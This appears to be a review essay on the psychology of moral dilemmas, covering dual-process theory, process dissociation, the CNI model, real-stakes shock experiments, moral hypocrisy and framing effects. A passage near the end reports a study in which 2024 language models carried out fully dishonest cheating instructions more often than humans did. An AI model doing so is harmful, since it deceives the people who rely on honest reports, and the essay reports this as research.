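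In the first two studies, people were about 0.65 points less confident on a seven-point scale when they rejected the ordinary sacrifice than when they rejected the reversed one. A third study, which asked how difficult and conflicted the decision felt, gave similar results. Remembering the complicated pattern did not reduce the difference. Under the serial model, these people should not have noticed the conflict, and under the parallel model, the load should have made them less likely to notice it. The results therefore fit the hybrid model best. But the dilemmas resembled Switch more than Footbridge, so the results do not show that the utilitarian intuition is equally strong when someone has to push a man to his death. Load also reduced utilitarian answers when participants said what they would do, but not when they said what was morally acceptable.

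Bago and De Neys reported a more direct test in 2019. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then thought about the dilemma and answered again. In about 74% of cases both answers were utilitarian, and in about 11% the answer changed from deontological to utilitarian. Some people do change their minds as Greene described, but those who ended up with a utilitarian answer had usually started with it, so most utilitarian judgments do not seem to require such a change.

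Greene now accepts that neither kind of response is reliably faster, and so has given up the contrast between fast and slow thinking that most of the experiments were designed to test. He still holds that the two kinds of response come from different processes, one more emotional and the other more rational. He bases this mainly on the studies of brain damage, and also draws on a proposal that people learn to value some actions apart from their outcomes.

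### Separating two inclinations

A person may approve of the push in Footbridge because she cares greatly about saving lives, or because killing bothers her little. People with psychopathic traits approve of more sacrifices than other people do, probably not because they are unusually concerned for the greater good.

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a method called process dissociation to separate these possibilities. It uses two versions of each dilemma. In the incongruent version, harm would bring a greater benefit, as when researchers experiment on animals to find a life-saving drug. In the congruent version, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, as when they experiment on animals to develop a skin-smoothing cosmetic. Someone who cares about consequences should accept the first experiment and reject the second, while someone who opposes such harm on principle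 should reject both.

The method assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability U. If she does not, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. The probabilities that she calls the act unacceptable are then:

p(unacceptable, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

p(unacceptable, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

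U = p(unacceptable, congruent) − p(unacceptable, incongruent)

D = p(unacceptable, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects 90% of congruent harms and 50% of incongruent ones. Her utilitarian score (U) is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and her deontological score (D) is 0.50 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.83. Ben also rejects 50% of incongruent harms but only 60% of congruent ones, so his U is 0.10 and his D is 0.56. Anna and Ben would appear equally utilitarian in a study using only classic dilemmas, although Anna has stronger utilitarian and deontological inclinations.

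Greene's theory predicts that people who reason more should have a higher U, but not necessarily a lower D. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, which reports eight studies with 4,204 participants. They measured reasoning with questionnaires about how much people enjoy careful thought, logic and arithmetic puzzles with intuitive but wrong answers, and games that reward planning. The evidence from classic dilemmas alone was inconclusive about whether these measures were linked to utilitarian judgment. In the five studies that used process dissociation, people who scored higher on reasoning tended to have a higher U, but there was no consistent difference in their D.

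This is the best behavioral evidence for a link between reasoning and utilitarian judgment, but it is correlational. People who reason well may differ from others in many ways, and the link may depend on how researchers measure reasoning. *Bright mind, moral mind?* describes three studies that found no relationship between intelligence and utilitarian judgment. Experiments that try to change how much people deliberate are also inconclusive. In the 12 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis that allowed the calculation, more deliberation raised U by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

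### The CNI model

In most sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing. Someone who prefers not to get involved therefore makes the same choice as someone who believes in moral rules. *Beyond Trolleyology* illustrates the difference with a reversed version of the Footbridge dilemma. The man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and his fall would save the five, but the bystander can grab his arm. A person who opposes letting him die will grab it, while one who prefers inaction will not.

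Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model in 2017 to measure this preference separately. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The model treats a decision as a series of forks:

1. With probability C, the person follows the consequences, and acts only if the benefits exceed the costs.
2. If she does not follow the consequences, she follows the moral norm with probability N. She then refuses to act if acting would cause direct harm, and acts if doing so would prevent it.
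3. If she follows neither, she chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I, whatever the situation.

To estimate the three numbers, researchers write four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a hospital director has a patient with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a medicine that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, the director can save her by taking her out of quarantine for treatment, at the risk of spreading the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. The table shows how often someone with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6 would choose to act. R stands for (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I), the probability of reaching the last fork and choosing to act, which is 0.14 here.

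| Action | Virus | Benefits exceed costs? | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine | Deadly | Yes | C + R = 0.44 |
| Give the fatal medicine | Cramps | No | R = 0.14 |
| Take her out of quarantine | Cramps | Yes | C + (1 − C) × N + R = 0.79 |
| Take her out of quarantine | Deadly | No | (1 − C) × N + R = 0.49 |

Researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with people's answers and finding the values of C, N and I that fit them best.

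Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used the model in three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants thought about reasons that would justify their answers, while others followed their gut reactions. Those who thought about reasons had a higher N in all three experiments. In the third, another group thought about their intuitions instead and showed no such increase, so stopping to think was not enough to raise N. Thinking about reasons had no consistent effect on C, which rose only in the second experiment, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

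These results are hard to reconcile with Greene's theory, which links reflection to consequences rather than norms. A study using only classic dilemmas could easily have missed them. Only the first row of the table has the structure of a classic dilemma, and in the first experiment thinking about reasons had no detectable effect on answers to dilemmas of that type. N rose, but so did the preference for action, and the two changes have opposite effects on these answers. In the example above, raising N from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering I from 0.6 to 0.5 leaves the probability of giving the medicine to stop a deadly virus at exactly 0.44.

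Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin have criticized the CNI model, arguing that participants may not understand the dilemmas as the researchers intended. For example, someone may refuse to give the medicine because she doubts that it will stop the virus. The model may count her refusal as obedience to a norm, even though she is thinking about consequences. Gawronski and colleagues replied in 2020 that Baron and Goodwin had confused patterns of answers with explanations for them. On this view, N measures how far people's answers depend on whether an action causes or prevents direct harm, whatever their reasons.

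In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin respond that the checks on the dilemmas are too weak. These checks require only that most participants agree with the researchers' classification, but a minority who disagree could still produce a difference between groups. They also argue that changing the order of the forks could change the conclusions, though they accept that it has not done so in most studies. Gawronski defends N as a description of people's answers, but if N is only that, an increase in N does not prove that people were thinking about moral rules. I scores are also less stable than C and N scores. When people retook the test a month later, the correlation between their first and second scores was above 0.8 for C and N but only 0.41 for I.

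### Whether any result could count against the theory

Quinlan and Cohen argue that researchers who use the standard tests assume what they should be testing. To infer a person's reasoning from her answer, they have to assume that she uses only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to a particular answer, and that she never makes a mistake. If half the participants approve of pushing the man, that half may have reasoned from consequences and the other half from duties, but they could also all have answered at random.

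Quinlan and Cohen extend this criticism to process dissociation and the CNI model, which also treat an unexpected answer as the absence of an inclination and never as an error. Two people who care only about the number of lives can get different U scores if one gives the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time and the other 30%. The first person rejects 90% of congruent harms and 10% of incongruent ones, which gives a U of 0.8 by the formulas above. The second rejects 70% and 30%, which gives a U of 0.4. Both get a D of 0.5, although neither has any deontological inclination. So the connection Patil and colleagues found between reasoning and U could arise partly because better reasoners make fewer mistakes.

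A defender can reply that mistakes do not explain everything. Patil and colleagues cite several studies in which people with psychopathic and similar traits had a lower D but not a higher U. If everyone cared only about consequences and differed only in how often they made mistakes, D would stay at 0.5. Something besides concern for consequences therefore seems to affect people's answers, whether or not it should be called "deontological".

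Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, which Cohen helped develop. It describes a single process in which people compare how much they value each option, and choose more slowly and less consistently when the values are close. In this account, people reject the push in Footbridge because they are biased toward inaction there, not because a separate process opposes it. Quinlan and Cohen report that the theory explains over 90% of the variation in choices and response times in experiments testing it. But a model can predict choices well without explaining why pushing creates a stronger bias than pulling a lever. Greene could say that this bias is the emotional response he described.

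The original version of Greene's theory predicted that cognitive load and time pressure would make utilitarian judgments less common, and the evidence has mostly gone against that prediction. Quinlan and Cohen's charge that no result could refute the theory is therefore too strong for this version, and they themselves use such failed predictions as evidence against the theory. The charge applies better to how Greene and other defenders have responded to awkward results. After the 2009 reanalysis, Greene shifted the emphasis from personal and impersonal dilemmas to deontological and utilitarian judgments, and he later dropped the claim about speed.

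Even the evidence from brain damage has this problem. Critics of the 2007 study argued that the damage included an area that Greene had said plays a role in utilitarian judgment, so the patients should have become less utilitarian, not more. Greene replied that the damage had weakened their emotional response but spared another area that they needed for reasoning. He may be right, but he offered this explanation after seeing the results. To answer Quinlan and Cohen, defenders would need to specify before a study which kinds of damage should make people more willing to push the man, which should make them less willing, and what result would lead them to abandon the theory.

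## Whether hypothetical dilemmas and stated judgments predict behavior

Greene's theory and its rivals rest mostly on answers to imaginary cases. Someone who approves of pushing the man in Footbridge may not be thinking like a utilitarian. She may also be wrong about what she would do on a real bridge. And in everyday life, she may often fail to do what she thinks is right. Researchers have studied each question separately, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

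### What a utilitarian answer measures

Bauman, McGraw and Warren (2012), in *Revisiting External Validity*, raised two objections to sacrificial dilemmas. Cases such as Switch and Footbridge usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference changed people's answers. The cases also often lack psychological realism, so they may not prompt the thoughts and feelings people have in real moral situations. In a 2014 version with Daniel Bartels, they added that people tend to find trolley cases amusing rather than sobering. The first objection has weakened as researchers have learned to vary one feature at a time, but the objection about realism remains.

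Plunkett and Greene (2019) reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of the dilemmas. They compare the dilemmas to the flashing checkerboards that vision researchers use to separate one process from another, even though nobody sees such patterns in daily life. They are interested in the fact that the same person accepts Switch and rejects Footbridge. In their view, the dilemmas are not meant to sort people into moral types, just as visual illusions are not meant to test eyesight.

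Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to the label "utilitarian" for people who approve of harming a few to save more. Utilitarianism permits such harm, but it also requires people to give a stranger's interests as much weight as their own. In 2015, Kahane and colleagues found that people who approved of more sacrifices did not show more concern for distant strangers or for humanity as a whole. In 2018 they published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures the two attitudes separately. Four statements concern instrumental harm, such as whether it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether people ought to give a kidney to someone who needs one. In the general public the two scores were only weakly related. People high in impartial beneficence tended to have more empathy, while those high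 in instrumental harm tended to have more psychopathic traits.

Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022) found a similar division in *Ends versus Means*, which gave the scale to 548 people, mostly students in Germany. Willingness to sacrifice one person in the classic trolley case correlated at 0.43 with instrumental harm and 0.21 with impartial beneficence. When participants could give some of their own money to charity, those with higher impartial beneficence gave more (0.22), but instrumental harm was unrelated to giving (0.00). Trolley answers therefore mainly measure how readily people accept harm as a means.

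Defenders of the dilemmas have largely stopped using them to label people utilitarian. In the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Paul Conway, who helped introduce process dissociation, accepts that dilemmas do not show whether ordinary people are utilitarians, but argues that they can still reveal the processes behind moral judgment. Kahane replies that the dilemmas people care about go far beyond trolley problems. Using process dissociation, Conway and Greene reported in 2018 that utilitarian answers partly reflect concern for others.

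### Shocks to mice

The best-known test with apparently real stakes comes from *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018). Belgian students first rated the options in ten sacrificial dilemmas. One or two weeks later, each came alone to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice in it and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said what they would do.

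Of the 192 students who faced real mice, 16% did not act to spare the five, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the choice. Students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what they said they would do about imaginary mice, but did not clearly predict what they did about real ones. Psychopathic traits and enjoyment of careful thought were both associated with utilitarian answers on paper, but they did not clearly predict behavior toward real mice either. Students whose ratings had favored utilitarian options did feel less uncomfortable and have fewer doubts about their choice.

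Bostyn and colleagues thought their results counted against Greene's theory, because a real dilemma should stir more emotion and so lead to more deontological choices. But their experiment is not a strong test of the theory, because pressing the button resembles Switch, where Greene expects little emotional resistance, and seeing five frightened mice could just as well strengthen the wish to spare them.

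The claim that dilemmas fail to predict behavior was also stronger than the data supported. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that finding a relationship in one group but not in another does not show that the two groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant (p = 0.32). The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no relationship, was 2.14 for the imaginary mice and 1.35 for the real ones, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error for the real mice of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Plunkett and Greene reanalyzed the data using the difference between each student's ratings of the utilitarian and deontological options. This measure came closer to predicting real choices (p = 0.077), and the data then favored neither a relationship nor its absence.

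Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that subtracting the ratings loses information, because it treats someone who finds both options acceptable like someone who finds neither acceptable. But they conceded that their study was too small to show whether dilemmas predict real choices less well than imaginary ones. Another weakness is that the students thought, on average, that there was a 55% chance the shocks were fake. Leaving out the 12 who were certain they were fake did not change the results, but many of the others may have acted partly on the hope that no mouse would suffer.

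The dispute over prediction does not affect the finding that more students pressed the button than said they would. This finding suggests that people misjudge how they will react, or that they give the answer that makes them look good when nothing is at stake. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Real stakes for people

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy, De Craene and colleagues (2025) had 794 participants across two studies decide whether two people or one other person would get a real, painful electric shock. All three were confederates working with the researchers. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, explains that participants who wanted to spare the pair had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder.

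According to the researchers' summary, participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted their choices moderately well. Bostyn himself calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay. This relationship, missing in the mouse experiment, appeared with more participants and real harm. The choices did not depend detectably on how close participants were to the confederates or on the confederates' gender.

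After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that the first choice did not predict the second. If roughly four in five participants chose the same option in each round, most would repeat their choice even if the two choices were unrelated.

Some participants gave the expected reasons, such as that it is better for one person to suffer than two. But others thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and some did not want to be responsible for deciding who got hurt. These answers support a different explanation of the gap between hypothetical and real choices, that written dilemmas leave out things that matter to people. A participant who shocks one person in the first round and two in the second may be following a principle of fairness throughout, but she will seem inconsistent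 to a researcher who scores her choices as utilitarian or deontological.

Real stakes do not always make people more willing to sacrifice someone. In a 2014 study by Gold, Colman and Pulford, participants could take a meal from one child in a Ugandan orphanage so that five others would keep theirs. Bénabou and colleagues set aside a donation that would treat five tuberculosis patients in one Indian state and prevent one expected death. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple it and prevent three expected deaths. Some participants knew the choice was imaginary, while others knew the researchers would carry out one choice in ten. The table shows how many people chose the sacrifice.

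| Sacrifice | Imaginary choice | Real or apparently real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five meals (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| Take one child's meal to save five meals (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |
| Withdraw treatment that would save one life to save three | 79% | 76% |

Bostyn and Roets suggest that people may react differently to inflicting pain than to taking away a benefit that exists only because of the experiment. This would fit the different results of the mouse and meal studies, but those studies also differed in their victims, their participants and the distance between victims and participants. The table does not support a general rule that people become more utilitarian when the stakes are real.

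Even if real stakes change the average choice, hypothetical answers may still predict who is more likely to choose the sacrifice. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested this with 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new study, the trolley would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had always minimized deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to minimize losses every time. But this comparison included easy cases in which one track was empty. When both tracks had bonuses on them, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

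### Consistency across different moral choices

If people were utilitarian or deontological by temperament, a trolley answer should predict choices in other situations where a good end requires questionable means. Bénabou and colleagues gave their participants five more tasks of this kind. In the basic choice behind four of them, participants could direct 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer or 2 euros to another participant, and 93% preferred the charity. The researchers then made the better outcome harder to accept:

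- In the lying game, participants had to deceive another person to obtain the donation.
- In the bribe game, they had to give another person 2 euros to make him trigger a larger donation.
- In the statement task, they had to declare anonymously that they supported the destruction of the environment.
- In the group game, other people had already destroyed the donation, so choosing it anyway was an empty gesture that cost someone 2 euros.

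In the remaining task, participants controlled a figure on a screen and lost money while it waited at red lights, although they could have walked it through.

Between 20% and 44% of participants made the deontological choice in each of these tasks, but they were seldom the same people from one task to the next. The trolley choice correlated at 0.16 with refusing to lie and at no more than 0.06 with any other task. Only about 10% of participants made four or more deontological choices out of six, and about 10% made none. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the same people behaved consistently when dividing money between themselves and others. The amounts they gave in any two of these games usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.4.

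These results are strong evidence that people do not fall into general utilitarian and deontological types. People may still have stable moral views, because the tasks involve different duties. Someone can firmly believe that lying is wrong and see no harm in an anonymous statement that nobody will use. Participants' choices about tuberculosis patients did correlate at 0.50 with their answers to the classic trolley case a week earlier or later. Stated judgments therefore seem to predict choices best when the two situations are very similar.

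### Acting on one's own moral judgments

A student who says she would not shock the single mouse and then does so may have changed her mind about what is right. In other cases, people fail to do what they still believe they should, often because they would have to give something up. In 2012, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone else suffer shocks for money when the money and the shocks were real than when they were imaginary.

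The American psychologist Daniel Batson suspected that many people want to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires, a motive he called moral hypocrisy. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 1997, participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers told participants that most people considered a coin flip the fairest method, and gave them a coin. About half the participants flipped it. If they had all followed the result, about half of them would have received the better task, but around nine in ten took it.

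Flipping the coin let participants feel fair while they ignored or reinterpreted the result. If they had simply given in to temptation, they would have had no reason to flip it. In a 1999 follow-up, participants who flipped the coin while sitting in front of a mirror took the better task only about half the time, which suggests that the flip lets people feel fair only while they avoid comparing their conduct with their standards. However, these groups were small, and claims that simple honesty reminders have an effect similar to the mirror's have not replicated well.

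People also differ in how much being moral matters to them. Psychologists call this moral identity and measure it by asking, for example, how good it would feel to be a generous and honest person. Hertz and Krettenauer combined 111 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral conduct, so differences in moral identity account for about 5% of the variation in conduct. The true figure may be lower, because many of the studies relied on people's reports of their own behavior. Moral identity did not predict choices in the mouse experiment, but both options there could seem right. It should matter more when people know what is right and are tempted to do something else.

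Professional ethicists think about morality for a living but do not appear to behave better than other professors. This suggests that thinking too little about morality is not the main reason people fail to act on their moral judgments. In a 2014 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 573 American professors. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the rest. These differences could easily have been due to chance. Ethicists were also no better at answering e-mails that appeared to come from students. A 2019 study of 417 professors in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that ethicists there reported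 eating less meat.

Schwitzgebel proposes that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, so a stricter opinion need not lead to stricter conduct. The surveys fit this view but cannot rule out that ethicists would have behaved worse in another career. The experiment on meat-ethics classes avoided this problem by assigning students to topics, and found a modest change in behavior.

Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in 2025 that people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. In some of their 13 experiments, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a computer program. About three-quarters were honest when they had to give the program explicit rules, but fewer than one in five asked for full accuracy when they only had to choose a goal on a scale from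 accuracy to profit.

Participants could earn money by cheating in every version, so greed alone cannot explain the difference. Like Batson's coin, the scale allowed people to profit without openly choosing to lie. Some may also have seen "profit" as a legitimate setting because the researchers offered it. In other experiments, participants wrote instructions for a human assistant or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often than the humans, but the 2024 models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human assistants did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

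## Order, framing and expertise, and the case for distrusting intuitions

Changing the stakes of a dilemma can change people's answers. People may also judge the same case differently depending on its wording or the case they read just before it.

An order effect is a difference in judgments that depends on which case people judge first. A framing effect is a difference that depends on how the same facts are described, such as whether the description counts the people who will live or those who will die. Some philosophers treat order effects as a kind of framing effect. Both can support a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. If someone condemns an act only because she read another case first, her judgment seems to be little evidence of whether the act is wrong.

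### Order effects in professional philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, although one might expect philosophers who know the trolley cases to be hard to sway. The table, with figures from Schwitzgebel's *Instability of philosophers' judgments* (2011), shows how many people rated the acts in Switch and Footbridge as equally good or bad.

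| Group | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order matters because judgments about Switch change more easily than judgments about Footbridge. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly to match, but those who have just approved of the switch seldom become more lenient about the push.

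Order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Footbridge first. The philosophers may have chosen a principle to fit their verdicts, much as Haidt would predict.

A second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), tested expertise under conditions more likely to reduce order effects. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of them had to wait 15 seconds after each case and consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62).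 The rating for pushing a man changed much less (d = 0.18).

The order of the cases shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not make the order effect smaller. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion. But the earlier finding that order affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. About 60% of them endorsed it whichever case came first, so the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is weak.

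Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that people may learn something from the first case that makes it reasonable to judge the second one differently. Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to learn much from cases they already know. Regina Rini wonders why order would sway a philosopher with a settled view, who should simply remember it. Perhaps it swayed only those without one. The 2015 results count against this, but Rini doubts that people asked out of context whether their opinions are "stable" will understand the question as she means it. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later study of five biases in expert philosophers. The experts were still susceptible to some of the biases, but perhaps less susceptible than laypeople to others.

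### How often a new description changes the verdict

The best-known framing effect comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 28% chose the gamble when the certain option was described as saving 200 people, but 78% did when it was described as letting 400 die. Philosophers in the 2015 study reacted about as strongly to the wording of similar cases. Only 32% chose the gamble when the options described lives saved, but 79% did when they described deaths.

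*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average framing effect in studies that compared separate groups was moderate (d = 0.50). But many results were suspiciously close to the threshold for statistical significance, and a correction for publication bias reduced the average to 0.22. More than four-fifths of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or a variation on it, so the average is a poor guide to judgments about other matters, such as lying or loyalty.

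Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, subtracted percentages to estimate how many people would change their verdict, which effect sizes do not show. In one experiment, participants judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When the buyer was first a stranger and later a friend, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% in the reverse order. Demaree-Cotton inferred that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The average across the experiments she collected was about 20%, so she concluded that about 80% of judgments would stay the same.

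McDonald and colleagues rightly reject this inference. The difference between groups is only the smallest possible share of people who would change their verdict. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under one description and 40% of another group approve under a second. If the second description only makes people less approving, 20% would change their verdict. But if it pushes some people one way and some the other, everyone could change, with the 60% who approved now disapproving and the other 40% now approving.

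Asking the same people twice would help, but people also change their answers when the description stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with only the characters' names changed. The researchers' summary for Imperfect Cognitions, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that 49% of ratings changed at least slightly and 14% of verdicts changed. Reflection does not seem to explain this, because the changes tended not to last when people judged the dilemmas a third time. Some of the changes may be due to careless answers. Comparing two groups would miss this instability, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

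### Foreign languages and other circumstances

In several early studies, people were more willing to push the man in Footbridge when they read the case in a foreign language. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) cites a pooled effect of d = 0.52 for Footbridge and only 0.11 for Switch. One explanation is that a foreign language stirs less emotion. But in one set of experiments, differences in reported distress did not explain the effect. It appeared for a mild dilemma about a lost wallet but not for one about killing a crying baby.

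Nadarevic and colleagues ran two preregistered studies in which German speakers read dilemmas in German or English, and neither found the foreign-language effect. The first had only 64 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect on any one dilemma. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found a small average effect (g = 0.23). The effect was larger for personal dilemmas such as Footbridge (g = 0.32), but they found no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas or everyday cases. So the effect may well exist in cases like Footbridge, but it is probably smaller than the early studies suggested. It is also unclear what the effect means, because two studies using process dissociation found that a foreign language lowered both utilitarian and deontological inclinations, which would also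 happen if people understood less and answered more at random.

A review of 53 articles on sacrificial dilemmas lists 36 circumstances that affect how often people give utilitarian answers, including mood, stress and the severity of the harm. Their average effect was g = 0.36, but this is probably too high, because the review covered influences that had worked in at least some studies and it found signs of publication bias. For influences thought to affect deliberation, it reported an average of 0.35, whereas the 2024 meta-analysis of such influences found almost no effect. Of the 53 articles, 37 found no effect across dilemmas in general, and most effects appeared only in certain kinds of dilemma.

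### The general debunking argument

The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from other beliefs. In simplified form, his argument is:

1. Moral intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors, such as order and wording.
2. Judgments that respond to irrelevant factors are unreliable.
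3. Unreliable judgments are not justified without independent support.
4. Therefore, moral intuitions are not justified without independent support.

Demaree-Cotton objects mainly to the second premise. Like eyesight, a judgment may be reliable enough even if an irrelevant factor could occasionally change it. Sinnott-Armstrong gives a 45% chance of error as a clear case of too much, and Demaree-Cotton estimates only a 20% chance that framing changes a judgment. The risk of error from a single frame would be lower still, at about 10%, because when two descriptions of the same case lead someone to opposite verdicts, one of the verdicts is right.

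But 20% is a minimum, and several influences may act at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing a verdict, there would be a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one did. Nobody knows whether real influences combine this way. How much error is acceptable also depends on the stakes. The philosopher Joshua May has defended moral beliefs by arguing that framing affects only a minority of them, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that even effects of that size would be a problem. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change the strength of an intuition without reversing it, which matters when someone has to weigh one intuition against another.

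Researchers also disagree about which factors are irrelevant. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a case in which shooting one captive would save the others. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought that Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the person in the case was "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% saying that Jim was obliged to shoot and 36% saying that "you" were. Sinnott-Armstrong counts the change of person as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. Even "200 people will be saved" might reasonably suggest "at least 200". Many of the 36 circumstances in the review, such as the severity of the harm, are plainly relevant to what someone should do.

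Some framing effects may arise because people have several stable intuitions that conflict, as a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests. *Moral preference reversals* reports a possible example from six studies with 719 participants. In these studies, people who judged acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When people compared the two acts side by side, the ranking reversed. Participants may have cared about both the method and the number of lives throughout, and given the numbers more weight once they could compare them. This would make their judgments more orderly than they look, but it would not show which ranking is correct.

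If the argument works, it is hard to limit it to quick intuitions. Sinnott-Armstrong wants people to support their intuitions with reasoning, but reflection did not reduce the order effects in the 2015 study. The claim that wording is morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, so it would need support too, although Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that both sides already accept it. But the evidence does not extend to every moral judgment. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton cites, changing the order lowered approval of turning the trolley from 94% to 78% but barely changed approval of pushing the man (46% and 48%). Nobody has shown that a change of wording would lead people to approve of torturing a child. Framing effects are therefore a better reason to distrust particular judgments than to distrust moral intuition as a whole.

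### Singer, Greene and Berker on deontological intuitions

Order most affects judgments about Switch, where most people give the utilitarian answer. This evidence alone might suggest that utilitarian judgments are less trustworthy than others. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene consider a different influence and conclude that utilitarian judgments are more trustworthy.

Singer, an Australian utilitarian philosopher, argued in 2005 that people recoil from pushing the man because our ancestors could harm each other only at close range and evolved strong feelings about it, but had no chance to evolve such feelings about switches. Singer thinks we should discount the feeling because how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference. He thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is more rational and less a product of this history. The Harvard philosopher Selim Berker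 objected in 2009 that concern for other people's welfare may have evolved too.

Berker also set out an argument that he found in Greene's early work. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, give it roughly as follows:

1. The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is personal, as in Footbridge, or impersonal, as in Switch.
2. This difference is morally irrelevant.
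3. Therefore, deontological intuitions respond to an irrelevant factor and carry no moral weight.

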